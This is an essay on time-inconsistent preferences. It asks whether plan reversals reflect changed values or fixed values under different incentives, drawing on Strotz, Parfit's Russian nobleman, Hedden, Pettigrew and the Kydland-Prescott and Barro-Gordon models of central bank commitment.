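# Time-inconsistent preferences: changing values, or one set of values under different incentives?

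## The two readings and how to tell them apart

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when it plans to do one thing later but predictably prefers another when the time comes. Economists study this pattern in saving and spending, and philosophers study it in temptation, promises and the rationality of plans. Robert Strotz gave it its first formal treatment in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a consumer who chooses the best plan of spending for the years ahead and is free to reconsider it later. Strotz concluded that the consumer will generally not keep to the plan, even if everything he expected about his future wants and means comes true.

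A similar everyday case is a student who sets her alarm for six so she can work before class, then switches it off and sleeps until nine. She has done this most mornings of the term, and at bedtime she could have predicted it. The earlier self is the student at bedtime, and the later self is the student at six. Both terms refer to one person at different times. In a lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, the economist Thomas Schelling described someone who cannot get up when the alarm goes off as behaving as if two selves took turns in command, but he declined to say whether there really are two.

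On the changing-values reading, at bedtime the student ranks a morning of work above a morning in bed, and by six her ranking has reversed.

On the fixed-values reading, she wants the same things throughout, and only her situation differs. *Decision points and utility* (2017), a post on the blog Scattered Thoughts, describes how that could happen. In the afternoon, the writer thinks he can either sleep in and be grumpy or get up early and be happy. In the morning he discovers a third option, to sleep five more minutes and then get up early and be happy. This option can look best without any change in his tastes, since he would presumably have liked it in the afternoon too. But it comes up again every five minutes, and he sleeps all morning without ever deciding to.

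### Commitment and ordinary learning

People often revise plans for good reasons, so the definition of time inconsistency needs to be more precise. An entry on the online forum LessWrong about updateless decision theory (the view that an agent should choose the act belonging to the policy it judged best before the evidence came in) defines it in terms of commitment. An agent is inconsistent over time if, given the chance to commit early, it would in some cases strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. Committing means removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Intending not to take the option isn't enough. Every night the student intends to get up, but she counts as time-inconsistent because she would also put the clock across the room so that she has to leave the bed to silence it, a trick Schelling (1980) listed among those people play on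 themselves.

Someone who plans to carry an umbrella if it rains, and leaves it at home under a clear sky, has revised nothing, because the plan was conditional and his earlier and later selves agree on it. LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives other cases that do not count as dynamic inconsistency. A person who does not want to swim on Tuesday but swims on Wednesday may have been tired on Tuesday. A smoker who thinks cigarettes are worth the money, and changes his mind when he learns that they cause lung cancer, has corrected a belief about consequences. The same entry also describes a whisky drinker who is inconsistent. On Tuesday he thinks that if he buys whisky the next day and feels extremely tempted to drink it before the weekend, he still should not. On Wednesday he buys it, feels tempted and drinks it. This counts as inconsistency because his Tuesday plan already covered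 the temptation.

Decision theory has an exact version of the umbrella example. Under the standard rule for learning, conditionalisation, an agent that becomes certain of some fact E sets its new degree of belief in any proposition A equal to its old degree of belief in A given E. An agent that expects to learn in this way can work out tonight what it will think best tomorrow, given each thing it might learn. It gains nothing by restricting its later choices, provided nobody else reacts to the plan in the meantime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* cites I. J. Good's 1967 proof that an agent that learns by this rule and maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision.

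Learning, then, is normally a reason to keep options open. Strotz thought people do not bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to have a wider choice later. Someone who gives something up to have a narrower choice is worried about something other than this uncertainty.

### What can differ between the two selves

Four things can change between bedtime and six o'clock:

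- the ranking of complete histories, where a complete history is a full description of how things go from start to finish, with dates;
- the date that counts as "now";
- the evidence;
- what the agent's choice can still affect.

On the changing-values reading, the two selves would rank the working morning and the morning in bed differently even if both had full descriptions of each. On the fixed-values reading, they would rank the fully described mornings the same way, but they choose differently because their positions differ. A self's position is what it knows and what its choice can still affect. An agent's incentives are what its values, given its position, favour among the acts still open to it, so on this reading only the incentives change.

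It may seem odd that two selves could agree about every history and still fall out over an act. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets out, shows how it happens. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight she intends to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. She need not actually drink it to be paid. Most people would rank the possible histories like this, at midnight and in the afternoon alike:

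million, no toxin > million, toxin > no million, no toxin > no million, toxin

At midnight she would gladly commit herself to drinking if she could, since the money is well worth a day's illness. (Kavka's rules forbid outside incentives and hypnotists, which makes it a puzzle.) By the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, and drinking would only make her ill. She cares about money and about avoiding illness as much as she did at midnight, but her choice can no longer affect whether she is paid.

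### The same-evidence test

We can tell the readings apart in a given case by asking whether the two selves would still rank complete histories differently if they had the same information. If so, the values have changed; if not, any conflict between the selves comes from their positions.

Suppose the student knew at bedtime that five more minutes in bed has nearly always meant three more hours, but has lost sight of this by six. If she ranks the working morning first again when reminded, she was wrong about what snoozing would lead to, and her values had not changed. If she takes the reminder in and still prefers the morning in bed, her ranking has changed. The test also works in reverse. At six she knows how tired she is. If she would not have wanted the clock out of reach had she known this at bedtime, she made the plan in partial ignorance, and her later self is acting on better information.

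The toxin case shows why the test has to be about how people rank whole histories, not which act they choose. The afternoon self will not drink even if she is told everything the midnight self knew, yet she still ranks the four histories as she did at midnight.

The test is harder to apply to real people than to state. The student may lie in bed while sincerely judging that it would be better to be up, in which case her behaviour is a poor guide to her ranking. Economists generally infer preferences from choices, and Halevy (2015) concedes in *Time Consistency* that many different mental processes could produce the same choices. A revised choice can equally be evidence of a changed ranking or a changed position. The economists Strack and Taubinsky identify special conditions under which the degree of time inconsistency can be estimated more robustly, which suggests that an ordinary reversal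 does little to settle which reading is right.

The comparison can also be rigged by changing how the histories are described. Critics of expected utility theory worry that describing outcomes finely enough can make any preferences look consistent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory explains. Here, if the morning in bed includes "sleep that feels irresistible at the time" only when the later self ranks it, the two selves will seem never to have compared the same things. Both selves must therefore rank the same list of histories, described in the same words. If the feeling of irresistible sleepiness matters, the earlier self's description must include it too.

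### Values that refer to "now"

The date that counts as "now" is harder to classify than the other items on the list. If someone's values don't depend on it, the passing of time alone doesn't change how they rank their options, but many people's values do. Strotz gives the example of the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. The weight he gives it stays the same as the day approaches if he values it because that day is his birthday, but the weight will probably grow if it depends on how far off the day is. The preference "I want rewards soon" is of the second kind. It is an indexical preference, one stated with words like "I", "here" or "now", so what satisfies it depends on who holds it and when.

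In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who prefers $100 today to $105 tomorrow, but prefers $105 in eleven days to $100 in ten. (The post swaps the two sums in places; I have corrected them here.) Ten days later, these basic preferences haven't changed, so she prefers $100 that day to $105 the next, although she earlier preferred to wait for the $105. Her preferences have stayed the same if the options are described by how far away they are, but have reversed if the options are described by date.

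Halevy's definitions make the connection exact. Let a person rank dated payments, and let her do it afresh on each day. Her preferences are

- *time consistent* if her ranking of any two dated payments is the same on whatever day she makes it;
- *time invariant* if she always ranks payments in the same way by their distance from the day of ranking (Halevy compares this to reading a stopwatch in place of a calendar);
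- *stationary* if, on any one day, postponing both payments by the same interval leaves their ranking alone.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose she is consistent and invariant, and today prefers a payment *x* after *a* days to a payment *y* after *b* days. By invariance, *k* days from now she will still prefer *x* after another *a* days to *y* after another *b* days. By consistency, she must already rank those dated payments the same way, so today she prefers *x* after *a* + *k* days to *y* after *b* + *k* days, as stationarity requires. The person in the money example is invariant but not stationary, so she cannot be consistent. Her choices conflict because her preferences over delays, counted from whenever she is choosing, stay the same.

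Strotz's explanation has elements of both readings. He wrote that it is rational for a man to drop yesterday's plan, though neither his tastes nor his knowledge have changed unexpectedly, because today he is a different person whose old discount function (the weights he puts on satisfactions at different distances in time) has moved forward in time. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, makes the same point in the language of physics. A person's frame of reference moves as time passes, and a change in her utility function is "germane" only if the move alters the relations among events. In Strotz's illustration, someone who gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1956 as in 1957 will keep to her plan when 1957 arrives. Among discounters of the kind he modelled, only those with a constant rate are sure to do so.

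Impatience of this sort falls under the changing-values reading because complete histories include dates, and the two selves would rank the dated histories differently even with the same information. This is a choice about how to classify cases, and it does not refute someone who insists she has always wanted the same thing, namely rewards soon. But her description does not remove the conflict, because on day 0 she would still pay to stop herself from taking the $100.

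Schwarz also warns against seeing a conflict where there is none. Someone likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she would like one today. She also knows that she will have one in nine days, so she would rather not have one in ten. Her preference about wine "today" will have flipped by day 10, but her present and later selves never disagree about day 10. The two days differ in what comes before and after the glass. Halevy says he assumes nothing about separability, the idea that the value of a payment is independent of what happens at other times. Schwarz thinks that ranking isolated payments relies on this assumption anyway. The wine example supports him and is a good reason to compare whole histories, including the past.

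### What depends on the reading

A person who faces such a conflict can plan in three ways. A naive planner ignores it, sets the alarm on the bedside table and expects to get up. A sophisticated planner foresees it and either commits herself in advance or settles for the best plan that her later self will carry out, such as an alarm at half past seven. A resolute planner gets up at six because that was the plan, whatever she would now prefer. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

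Which of these is sensible depends partly on whether the later self makes a mistake. If values change, she may not be making one. Strotz held that it is not rational to keep to a plan only because it once looked best, and that a person at odds with herself over time shows no obvious irrationality so long as she allows for the conflict when she plans. The philosopher Craig Callender argues that discounting at a non-constant rate is often perfectly rational. If values are fixed, the two selves share a standard by which the later one could be wrong, and the student who believes in her five minutes is wrong by it. But the afternoon self who doesn't drink the toxin has no false beliefs, so shared values alone don't show that she is mistaken.

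David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think she should still follow her midnight plan and drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on dynamic choice, they hold that a rational agent deliberates in the way that best serves her concerns, and an agent who sticks to plans she did well to adopt ends up with the million. Many philosophers find that conclusion unbelievable. Michael Bratman defends a more modest pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and gives weight to whether the agent will regret departing from it. At the other extreme, DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* draws on Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", on which a person is not in principle a single decision-maker across different times. On that view, she has no reason to follow an earlier plan just because she made it.

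Binding the later self also looks different under each reading. If the student at six still ranks the working morning first, the clock across the room is self-management. If she does not, her earlier self is acting first to impose its preference on the later one. The method of binding matters too, since a penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early leaves the later self a choice, while Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, left himself none. Strotz asked at which date a person is sovereign if he sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it. He doubted that the question had an answer, since he regarded the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals".

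The same doubt affects how to judge a foreseeable loss. Shefrin's chapter reports that when people discount the near future more steeply than the distant one and follow the best plan they will actually carry out, some other plan would be better according to every utility function they hold over their lives. Passing up that better plan would be a mistake for a single agent with one set of values, but several agents who want different things and cannot bind one another can end up with the same loss without any of them making a mistake.

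## When the aims themselves are replaced: the Russian nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Parfit thinks that if the man asks her in middle age to revoke the document, she might plausibly feel that he cannot release her from the promise, as though she had obligations to two different people.

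Paul Christiano, a researcher who writes on decision theory, uses a starker example to analyse Newcomb's problem. A creature pursues its goals rationally on any given day, but at midnight those goals change completely. On Monday it tries to create art and beauty, on Tuesday joy and happiness, and on Wednesday it may want something else. On Monday it would stop the change if it could, because after midnight it will no longer work on art and beauty.

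Suppose the young Russian learns everything the middle-aged landowner will know, such as what the estate earns, what his children will need and how the peasants would farm the land. If that made him want to keep the land, the two selves would share their values, and the young one would only have been ignorant. But in Parfit's story the man fears losing his ideals, and even with the same information the two selves disagree about whether it is better to give the peasants the land or keep it. Both are choosing between the same two futures for the estate, so, unlike in the toxin puzzle, a difference in what each self can still affect doesn't explain the conflict. Real landowners who turn conservative will usually have learned something too, so their cases are harder to classify than the creature's, where only the goals change at midnight.

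### What each self has reason to do

The creature makes no mistake when it drops the art on Tuesday. It now wants joy and happiness, and Christiano argues that it has no special reason to go back to Monday's projects. Similarly, the landowner can rationally try to get out of the document, since giving the estate away would go against what he now cares about. But the young man can also rationally bind him to it. He wants the peasants to have the land, he can predict that his older self will try to keep it, and the document is a good way to stop him.

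Christiano thinks a creature whose goals change should respect the goals of its predecessors and successors in much the same way as it respects those of other agents. By that standard, the young man needs to justify disposing of an estate that the older man will want to use for different plans. He could reply that the estate is at least as much his as the older man's.

The economist Robin Hanson and the computer engineer Wei Dai disagreed in an online exchange about whether the conflict itself is irrational. Dai had always regarded consistency over time as a standard part of individual rationality, since an agent whose values change will make later decisions that work against its earlier ones. Hanson replied that such conflicts are unfortunate but hardly irrational. He argued that if two people can want different things at the same time without being irrational, so can one person at different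 times. He did not extend this to beliefs, because values are about the person who holds them, while beliefs are about the world and so shouldn't change just because the believer has.

Hanson's comparison supports the claim that neither self is at fault merely for disagreeing with the other, but it doesn't show that the earlier self should do nothing about the disagreement. One argument on Dai's side is that people who could easily bind their future selves, and had no objection to doing so, would be irrational to let those selves have different preferences. One reply is that a slave owner would also like to mould his slaves to share his preferences, and we shouldn't treat our future selves as slaves. A gentler proposal from the same exchange is that both selves could do better by compromising on their preferences.

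### Two donations that cancel out

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, tells a version of the nobleman's story that shows what the two selves could gain from a compromise. The nobleman is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. At 60 he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that commits $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he makes both donations, their effects cancel. The two selves rank the possibilities like this:

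- at 20: left only > neither > both > right only
- at 60: right only > neither > both > left only

At 20 he does better by signing, whatever he does at 60, and at 60 he does better by giving to the right, whatever he did at 20. So he gives to both sides and achieves nothing, although at both ages he would rather have given to neither. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

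Philosophers have often argued that preferences are irrational if they lead to a foreseeable loss of this kind. Hedden points out that they use this argument against intransitive preferences, such as preferring apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple, but are reluctant to use it against someone whose preferences have changed. He rejects the argument altogether because it assumes that rationality can require a person to avoid a whole sequence of actions. In his view, rational requirements apply only to the decisions a person can make at the moment.

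Hedden defends this with the example of a hiker at a raging creek. She is able to cross it but seriously doubts that she can, and it would be bizarre to call her irrational for looking for another way round. So what she ought to do must depend on what she believes is within her control. At 20, the nobleman can decide whether to sign the contract, but unless he can bind himself, he can't decide what he will do at 60. He doesn't choose the pair of donations at either age, so he never chooses it irrationally. People don't usually call two prisoners irrational for betraying each other, and Hedden thinks the same should apply to two stages of one life.

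This assumes that a rational person may be unable to settle today what she will do later. Hedden acknowledges the alternative that rationality requires the ability to make decisions that bind one's later selves, and mentions work by Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard that may support it. On that view, the loss would reveal a failure of agency, even if neither set of preferences were at fault.

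If the nobleman can bind himself at 20, he will donate to the left and stop himself from later donating to the right. That avoids the waste but leaves him at 60 with the outcome he likes least. Prisoners who could make a binding agreement would both gain by it, but the nobleman's younger self acts first, so he can impose his favourite outcome without bargaining with his older self.

### Time-slice rationality

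Hedden's treatment of the nobleman is part of a wider theory, time-slice rationality, which DiGiovanni draws on to argue against dynamic consistency. A time-slice is a person at a moment. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, which is about belief, Hedden says that the attitudes someone ought to have now don't depend directly on those she has at other times. Her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes affect what she should think in the same way as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

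One of his arguments comes from puzzles about personal identity. A woman enters a teletransporter in New York, which scans her body, vaporises it, and creates one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman who went in. But to work out what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe, we only need to know what evidence she has. A rule that tied her beliefs to "her own" earlier ones would require us to settle first whether she is the same person.

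One worry is that this makes changing one's mind too easy. Hedden describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything. Frank seems irrational, while a group of physicists who hold those same views between them may not. Hedden attributes the difference to evidence. The physicists have different evidence, but Frank's stays the same, and a given body of evidence supports only one set of beliefs. For part of the day, then, Frank must believe something his evidence doesn't support, and that is his mistake, rather than the switching itself.

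Hedden's 2015 book *Reasons Without Persons* extends the idea to preferences. Lenman's 2017 review, *Reasons without Humans*, quotes the book's principle that only one set of "ultimate" preferences is rational given a body of total evidence. These are preferences over complete possible worlds, so they correspond to rankings of complete histories. On this principle, if the young socialist and the old conservative still rank complete histories differently once they share all their evidence, at least one of them is irrational.

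This doesn't contradict what Hedden says about the donations. The nobleman is irrational at one age or the other (or both) because his preferences at that age are the wrong ones, not because they changed or because the change cost him money. Hedden can therefore accept Hanson's comparison between selves and persons but reject the tolerance Hanson draws from it, since the principle applies equally to two people with the same evidence and different ultimate preferences.

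It is a very strong principle. Hedden's argument, as Lenman quotes it, is that people can plausibly know the basic facts about value without observation, and an ideally rational agent is certain of everything that can be known in this way. So whenever one world is better than another, she is certain that it is. Lenman finds this argument far too quick. He doubts that any interesting facts about value are independent of human nature and society, and says Hedden doesn't explain how a rational agent would get from her evidence to such facts. Without a better argument, the principle gives no reason to think that either the socialist or the conservative must be irrational.

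Lenman also objects that nobody has preferences over complete possible worlds, which are too large and complex to think about. This objection also applies to the same-evidence test if we take "complete" literally. But in practice the test only requires the two selves to compare histories that differ in a few stated respects, such as who gets the estate, and the nobleman can do that at either age.

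Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, raises a different objection to the theory. He accepts that what someone ought to believe at a moment may depend only on her state at that moment, but he denies that this is all there is to rationality. An arrow doesn't move at any single instant, but it still moves over time. Similarly, reasoning takes time, and there may be rules about how to do it that a person cannot break or follow in an instant.

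To show what a moment-by-moment view leaves out, Podgorski imagines a woman who forms a belief by reasoning from her evidence. He then imagines two other women. One is halfway through the same reasoning when lightning strikes her and makes her forget it. Lightning puts the other woman's brain into exactly that halfway state, and she goes on to form the belief. Between them, the two pass through the same momentary states as the first woman, but neither forms a belief in response to evidence. Podgorski concludes that whether a belief is formed rationally depends on how one state causes the next.

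Podgorski is discussing belief, but a similar point about preferences would matter for the nobleman. If the landowner became a conservative after years of argument and reflection, he may have a better claim to his wife's consent than if a blow to the head had changed his politics. His ranking of preferences, and its conflict with the young socialist's, could be the same in either case.

In reply, Hedden finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there might be rational requirements on processes such as reasoning. He holds that these would be derivative, in that a way of reasoning would count as rational only if it tended to lead people to the attitudes they ought to have at each moment. That is a natural answer if there is one correct set of attitudes. Someone who doubts that there is one correct set of preferences will find it harder to say what a good process of changing them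 should lead to.

### Weighing the selves together

The young Russian consulted only the values he had when he signed the document. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that a person whose values change should give some weight to those she had in the past and those she may have in the future. He treats her selves as a group for whom she has to make a decision. If the group's members only had different information, she could learn what each believes, update her own beliefs and act on the result, and nobody could complain of unfairness, because everyone's beliefs aim at the truth. They could complain if she consulted only her own values. So Pettigrew uses the present self's beliefs about the world and combines the values of all the selves:

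*U*(*h*) = *α*₁*U*₁(*h*) + *α*₂*U*₂(*h*) + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ(*h*)

Here *U*ᵢ(*h*) is the utility that self *i* assigns to history *h*, and the weights *α*ᵢ add up to 1. When the outcome is uncertain, she averages these combined utilities using her present probabilities and chooses the act with the highest average.

Suppose the nobleman wanted to keep the estate as a boy, wants to give it away at 25, and will want to keep it at 60. With invented numbers:

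| | Boy of 12 | Man of 25 | Man of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peasants get the land | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| He keeps the land | 6 | 0 | 8 |

At 25 he gives a weight of 0.2 to the boy he was, 0.5 to his present self and 0.3 to the man he will be at 60. Giving the land away scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6, and keeping it scores 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.6, so he should sign the document.

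The result depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, keeping the land wins narrowly, by about 4.7 to 4.3. Pettigrew mentions similarity to the present self and closeness in time as possible reasons to give some selves more weight. But if the present self always gets the most weight, the original conflict returns. At 60 the nobleman would give himself a weight of 0.5 and his 25-year-old self only 0.3, and keeping the land would win by 5.2 to 3.6. He would then want to revoke the document that the same rule led him to sign. Weights that stay the same throughout his life avoid this, as Pettigrew notes for an unweighted average. The combined values he uses to make decisions then stay fixed even though the values of his individual selves change. The nobleman would have to agree at both ages to treat his socialism and his conservatism as equally important, but as a young man he thinks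 of the conservative as someone who has lost what mattered.

The result also depends on the scale used for each self's utilities. Utility has no natural unit, so doubling every figure in the last column would describe the 60-year-old's own preferences equally well. With the original weights, keeping the land would then score 6.0 and beat giving it away. The method therefore needs a way to compare how strongly different selves care about things, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether one exists.

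The answer can also change with how much detail is used to describe the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. If the outcome is described only as becoming Sophie's parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1, but if the description includes her temperament, adopting scores 0, because the parent's feelings about each temperament will shift as he learns more about her. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about, which is hard for someone who doesn't yet know what he will care about at 60.

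### Did he only change his beliefs?

The landowner might deny that his values have changed. He could say that he has always wanted to do what is right, and that as a young man he wrongly believed this meant giving the land away. Pettigrew considers a general version of this view, on which how much a person values something is just her estimate of its objective value. Someone who thinks an army career is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1 will value it at 5. If she later becomes 90 per cent confident in the higher figure, she will value it at 8.2, a change in preference that comes from a change in belief.

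The young nobleman's precautions would be puzzling if he expected to learn something. A person who is certain that better evidence will convince her tomorrow should be convinced already. If he thought that by middle age he would discover good reasons to keep the land, he should take that into account now and leave himself free to act on it. He asks for his wife's promise because he expects his ideals to fade, not to turn out mistaken.

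The nobleman could still say that his later self will have false moral beliefs. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in outer space. Knowing this gives him no reason to believe it now. Pettigrew then considers Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If Fernando's moral beliefs will shift for no good reason, he should act on his current ones and sign. If the same is true of the nobleman, his document protects him from an error he can foresee, and binding his later self is much easier to justify.

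But a foreseeable change in moral belief isn't necessarily an error. Fernando's partner, Franklin, would now rather give to health charities than educational ones, and expects to prefer educational ones by the time he retires. He thinks that both views are reasonable and that he will change his mind reasonably. His later self won't be better or worse informed. If the evidence allows more than one reasonable view of what is valuable, two selves with the same evidence can still rank complete histories differently. Calling these rankings beliefs about value rather than values removes the conflict only if the evidence supports a single answer, and Pettigrew finds such strong objectivism about value implausible.

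In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker take a different approach, trying to explain apparent changes in taste without assuming that underlying tastes have changed. On their account, someone who listens to a lot of music comes to want more of it because practice has made her better at appreciating it, so an hour of listening now gives her more of something she wanted all along.

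A case from Pettigrew shows why this can be a good explanation. He prefers lemon sorbet on Monday and dark chocolate ice cream on Friday. If someone asks him on Monday what to deliver on Friday, he should choose the chocolate, because he wants to enjoy what he eats and on Friday he will enjoy the chocolate more. His Monday self has no reason to bind his Friday self to the sorbet, because the two selves agree about the complete history, including which flavour he eats on which day.

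Similarly, the nobleman might always have wanted the respect of the people around him. At 25 his friends are radicals who admire him for giving up his land, and at 60 his neighbours are landowners who would think him a fool for it. If he would still want to keep the estate after moving back among radicals, that would be evidence against this explanation. The promise he asks of his wife is also hard to explain this way, since a young man who wanted only the respect of his neighbours at each age would have no reason to commit himself to being ridiculed at 60.

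The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List instead treat the agent's ranking of combinations of properties as fixed. In their model, each option has various properties, and only some of these motivate the agent at a given time. Her preferences between options change as different properties come to motivate her. At 25 the nobleman may be moved only by the fact that giving the land away relieves poverty, and at 60 only by the fact that keeping it preserves the family estate. His choice changes, but his view of how relieving poverty compares with preserving the estate may stay the same.

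The model predicts that if both considerations move him equally at both ages, he will make the same choice at 25 and at 60. If he still gives the land away at 25 and keeps it at 60, then either the way he weighs them has changed or some other property is affecting his choice. The model can also limit which changes make sense. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* suggests that someone who is no longer motivated by the fact that philosophy is an intellectual pursuit might come to prefer carpentry, but probably not mathematical logic. It adds that reason-based models like this one don't cover some changes, such as when someone who had no preference between two options forms one.

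Even if the model fits the nobleman, his values aren't fixed in the sense that matters for the conflict. At 60 he can know that the land would relieve poverty and still be unmoved. With the same information at both ages, he still ranks the two complete histories in opposite orders, and at 25 he still has a reason to bind himself. A deeper ranking stays fixed and helps explain why this one changed.

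We can always find something that stays fixed if we describe it generally enough. We could say that the nobleman has always wanted to get whatever he approves of at the time. Any change of heart would fit this description, so it doesn't explain why he became a conservative rather than a monk. Pettigrew shows that it is also a bad guide to choice. Someone who valued only this should be willing to change her values in any way, as long as she would get more of what she came to want. The young Russian doesn't think like that. He wants the peasants to have the land, and he worries that he will one day be content to keep it.

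## When the aims stay and the incentives change: the central bank and the hitchhiker

The nobleman abandons his plan because he comes to want something else. But a planner can also abandon the best plan without any change in what they want, as the economists Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They assumed that everyone agrees on one fixed objective for society, and that policymakers know what effects their measures will have and when. Even then, policymakers who choose the best measure at each date will typically achieve that objective less well than policymakers who follow a good rule.

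One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the best response is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government could announce that it will never build any, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build there, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

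The general argument needs only two periods. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the government's policies, *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do in each period, and *S* a measure of how well things go overall. People look ahead, so *x*₁ depends on *p*₂ as well as *p*₁. By the second period *x*₁ is in the past, and the government chooses *p*₂ so that

∂*S*/∂*p*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*p*₂) = 0

The first term is the direct effect of the policy, and the second is its effect through what people do in the second period. A government that could fix *p*₂ in advance would also count its effect on what people do in the first period:

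∂*S*/∂*p*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*p*₂) + (∂*x*₁/∂*p*₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0

On the flood plain, the extra term is the value of discouraging people from building. It drops out only if people's earlier decisions don't depend on the later policy, or if those decisions don't affect *S*. The objective *S* is the same in both equations. Kydland and Prescott contrast this with a problem Robert Pollak studied in 1968, where plans break down because successive generations have different preferences.

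### The promise of zero inflation

Their best-known example is inflation, which Barro and Gordon (1983) present in a simple model in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. A central bank dislikes inflation but benefits when inflation is higher than people expected, because the surprise can reduce unemployment and shrinks the real value of government debt. The United States had about $1 trillion of public debt in 1981, so Barro and Gordon valued 1 per cent of surprise inflation at about $10 billion.

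Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expected, both in per cent. With a weight of 1 on the cost of inflation and 2 on the benefit of surprise, the bank's loss is

*L* = π²/2 − 2(π − πᵉ)

The bank wants to keep this loss as low as possible. Suppose it promises zero inflation in January, people then form their expectations, and the bank chooses the inflation rate in December. If people believe the promise and the bank keeps it, the loss is 0.

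But once people expect zero, the bank can do better. Each extra point of inflation brings a benefit of 2 but does more harm than the last, and the harm from an extra point reaches 2 when inflation is 2 per cent. Choosing 2 gives a loss of 2 − 4 = −2, which is a gain. People who understand this will expect 2 per cent from the start. The bank's best choice is still 2, because the benefit of an extra point doesn't depend on what people expected. Nobody is surprised, and the loss is 2.

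| People expect | The bank chooses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |

The bank ranks these four histories in the order shown, in both January and December. In January, people will expect whatever they can foresee the bank doing, so a bank that could commit itself would be choosing between the second and third rows, and it would choose zero. By December, expectations are fixed. The bank can choose between the first two rows if people expect zero, or between the last two if they expect 2 per cent, and in both cases it prefers 2 per cent. It has learned nothing that it didn't foresee, so by the same-evidence test its values haven't changed. The choices differ because in January the bank could still affect what people expect.

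Barro and Gordon stress that a bank with ordinary preferences can face this temptation. Taxes and unemployment benefits may leave people working less than would be best for everyone, and a surprise partly corrects this. Kydland and Prescott point out that a policymaker in this position takes the whole future into account, so the bank isn't being short-sighted. It leaves out only the effect of its choice on expectations that people have already formed.

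The problem can arise without a conflict of values between the bank and the public. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that it arises even if all households are alike and the government wants only what is best for them. She adds that this harmony is partly an illusion, because the households' interests are symmetric but not identical. Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations*, make a similar qualification about taxes, since people value public goods but would rather not pay for them. These conflicts are between households, not between the bank in December and the bank in January.

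Real policymakers may break promises for other reasons. A new government may care more about unemployment than the last one did, which would be a change of values. Stokey suspects that many of the biggest policy mistakes come from incompetence or pressure from interest groups. The model proves that policymakers can break a plan without changing their values, but we can't learn from it how often real policymakers do this.

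### Rules and reputation

Kydland and Prescott suggest that Congress could set rules for monetary and fiscal policy by law, with any change taking effect only after two years. By then people would have adjusted their expectations, so the change couldn't surprise them.

Barro and Gordon consider whether the bank's reputation could replace a law. Suppose people trust the bank as long as last year's inflation matched their expectations, but after a surprise they expect 2 per cent for a year before trusting it again. If the bank breaks a promise of zero inflation, it gains 2 this year and loses 2 next year. If it cares even slightly less about next year than this year, breaking the promise is worthwhile, so nobody will believe it.

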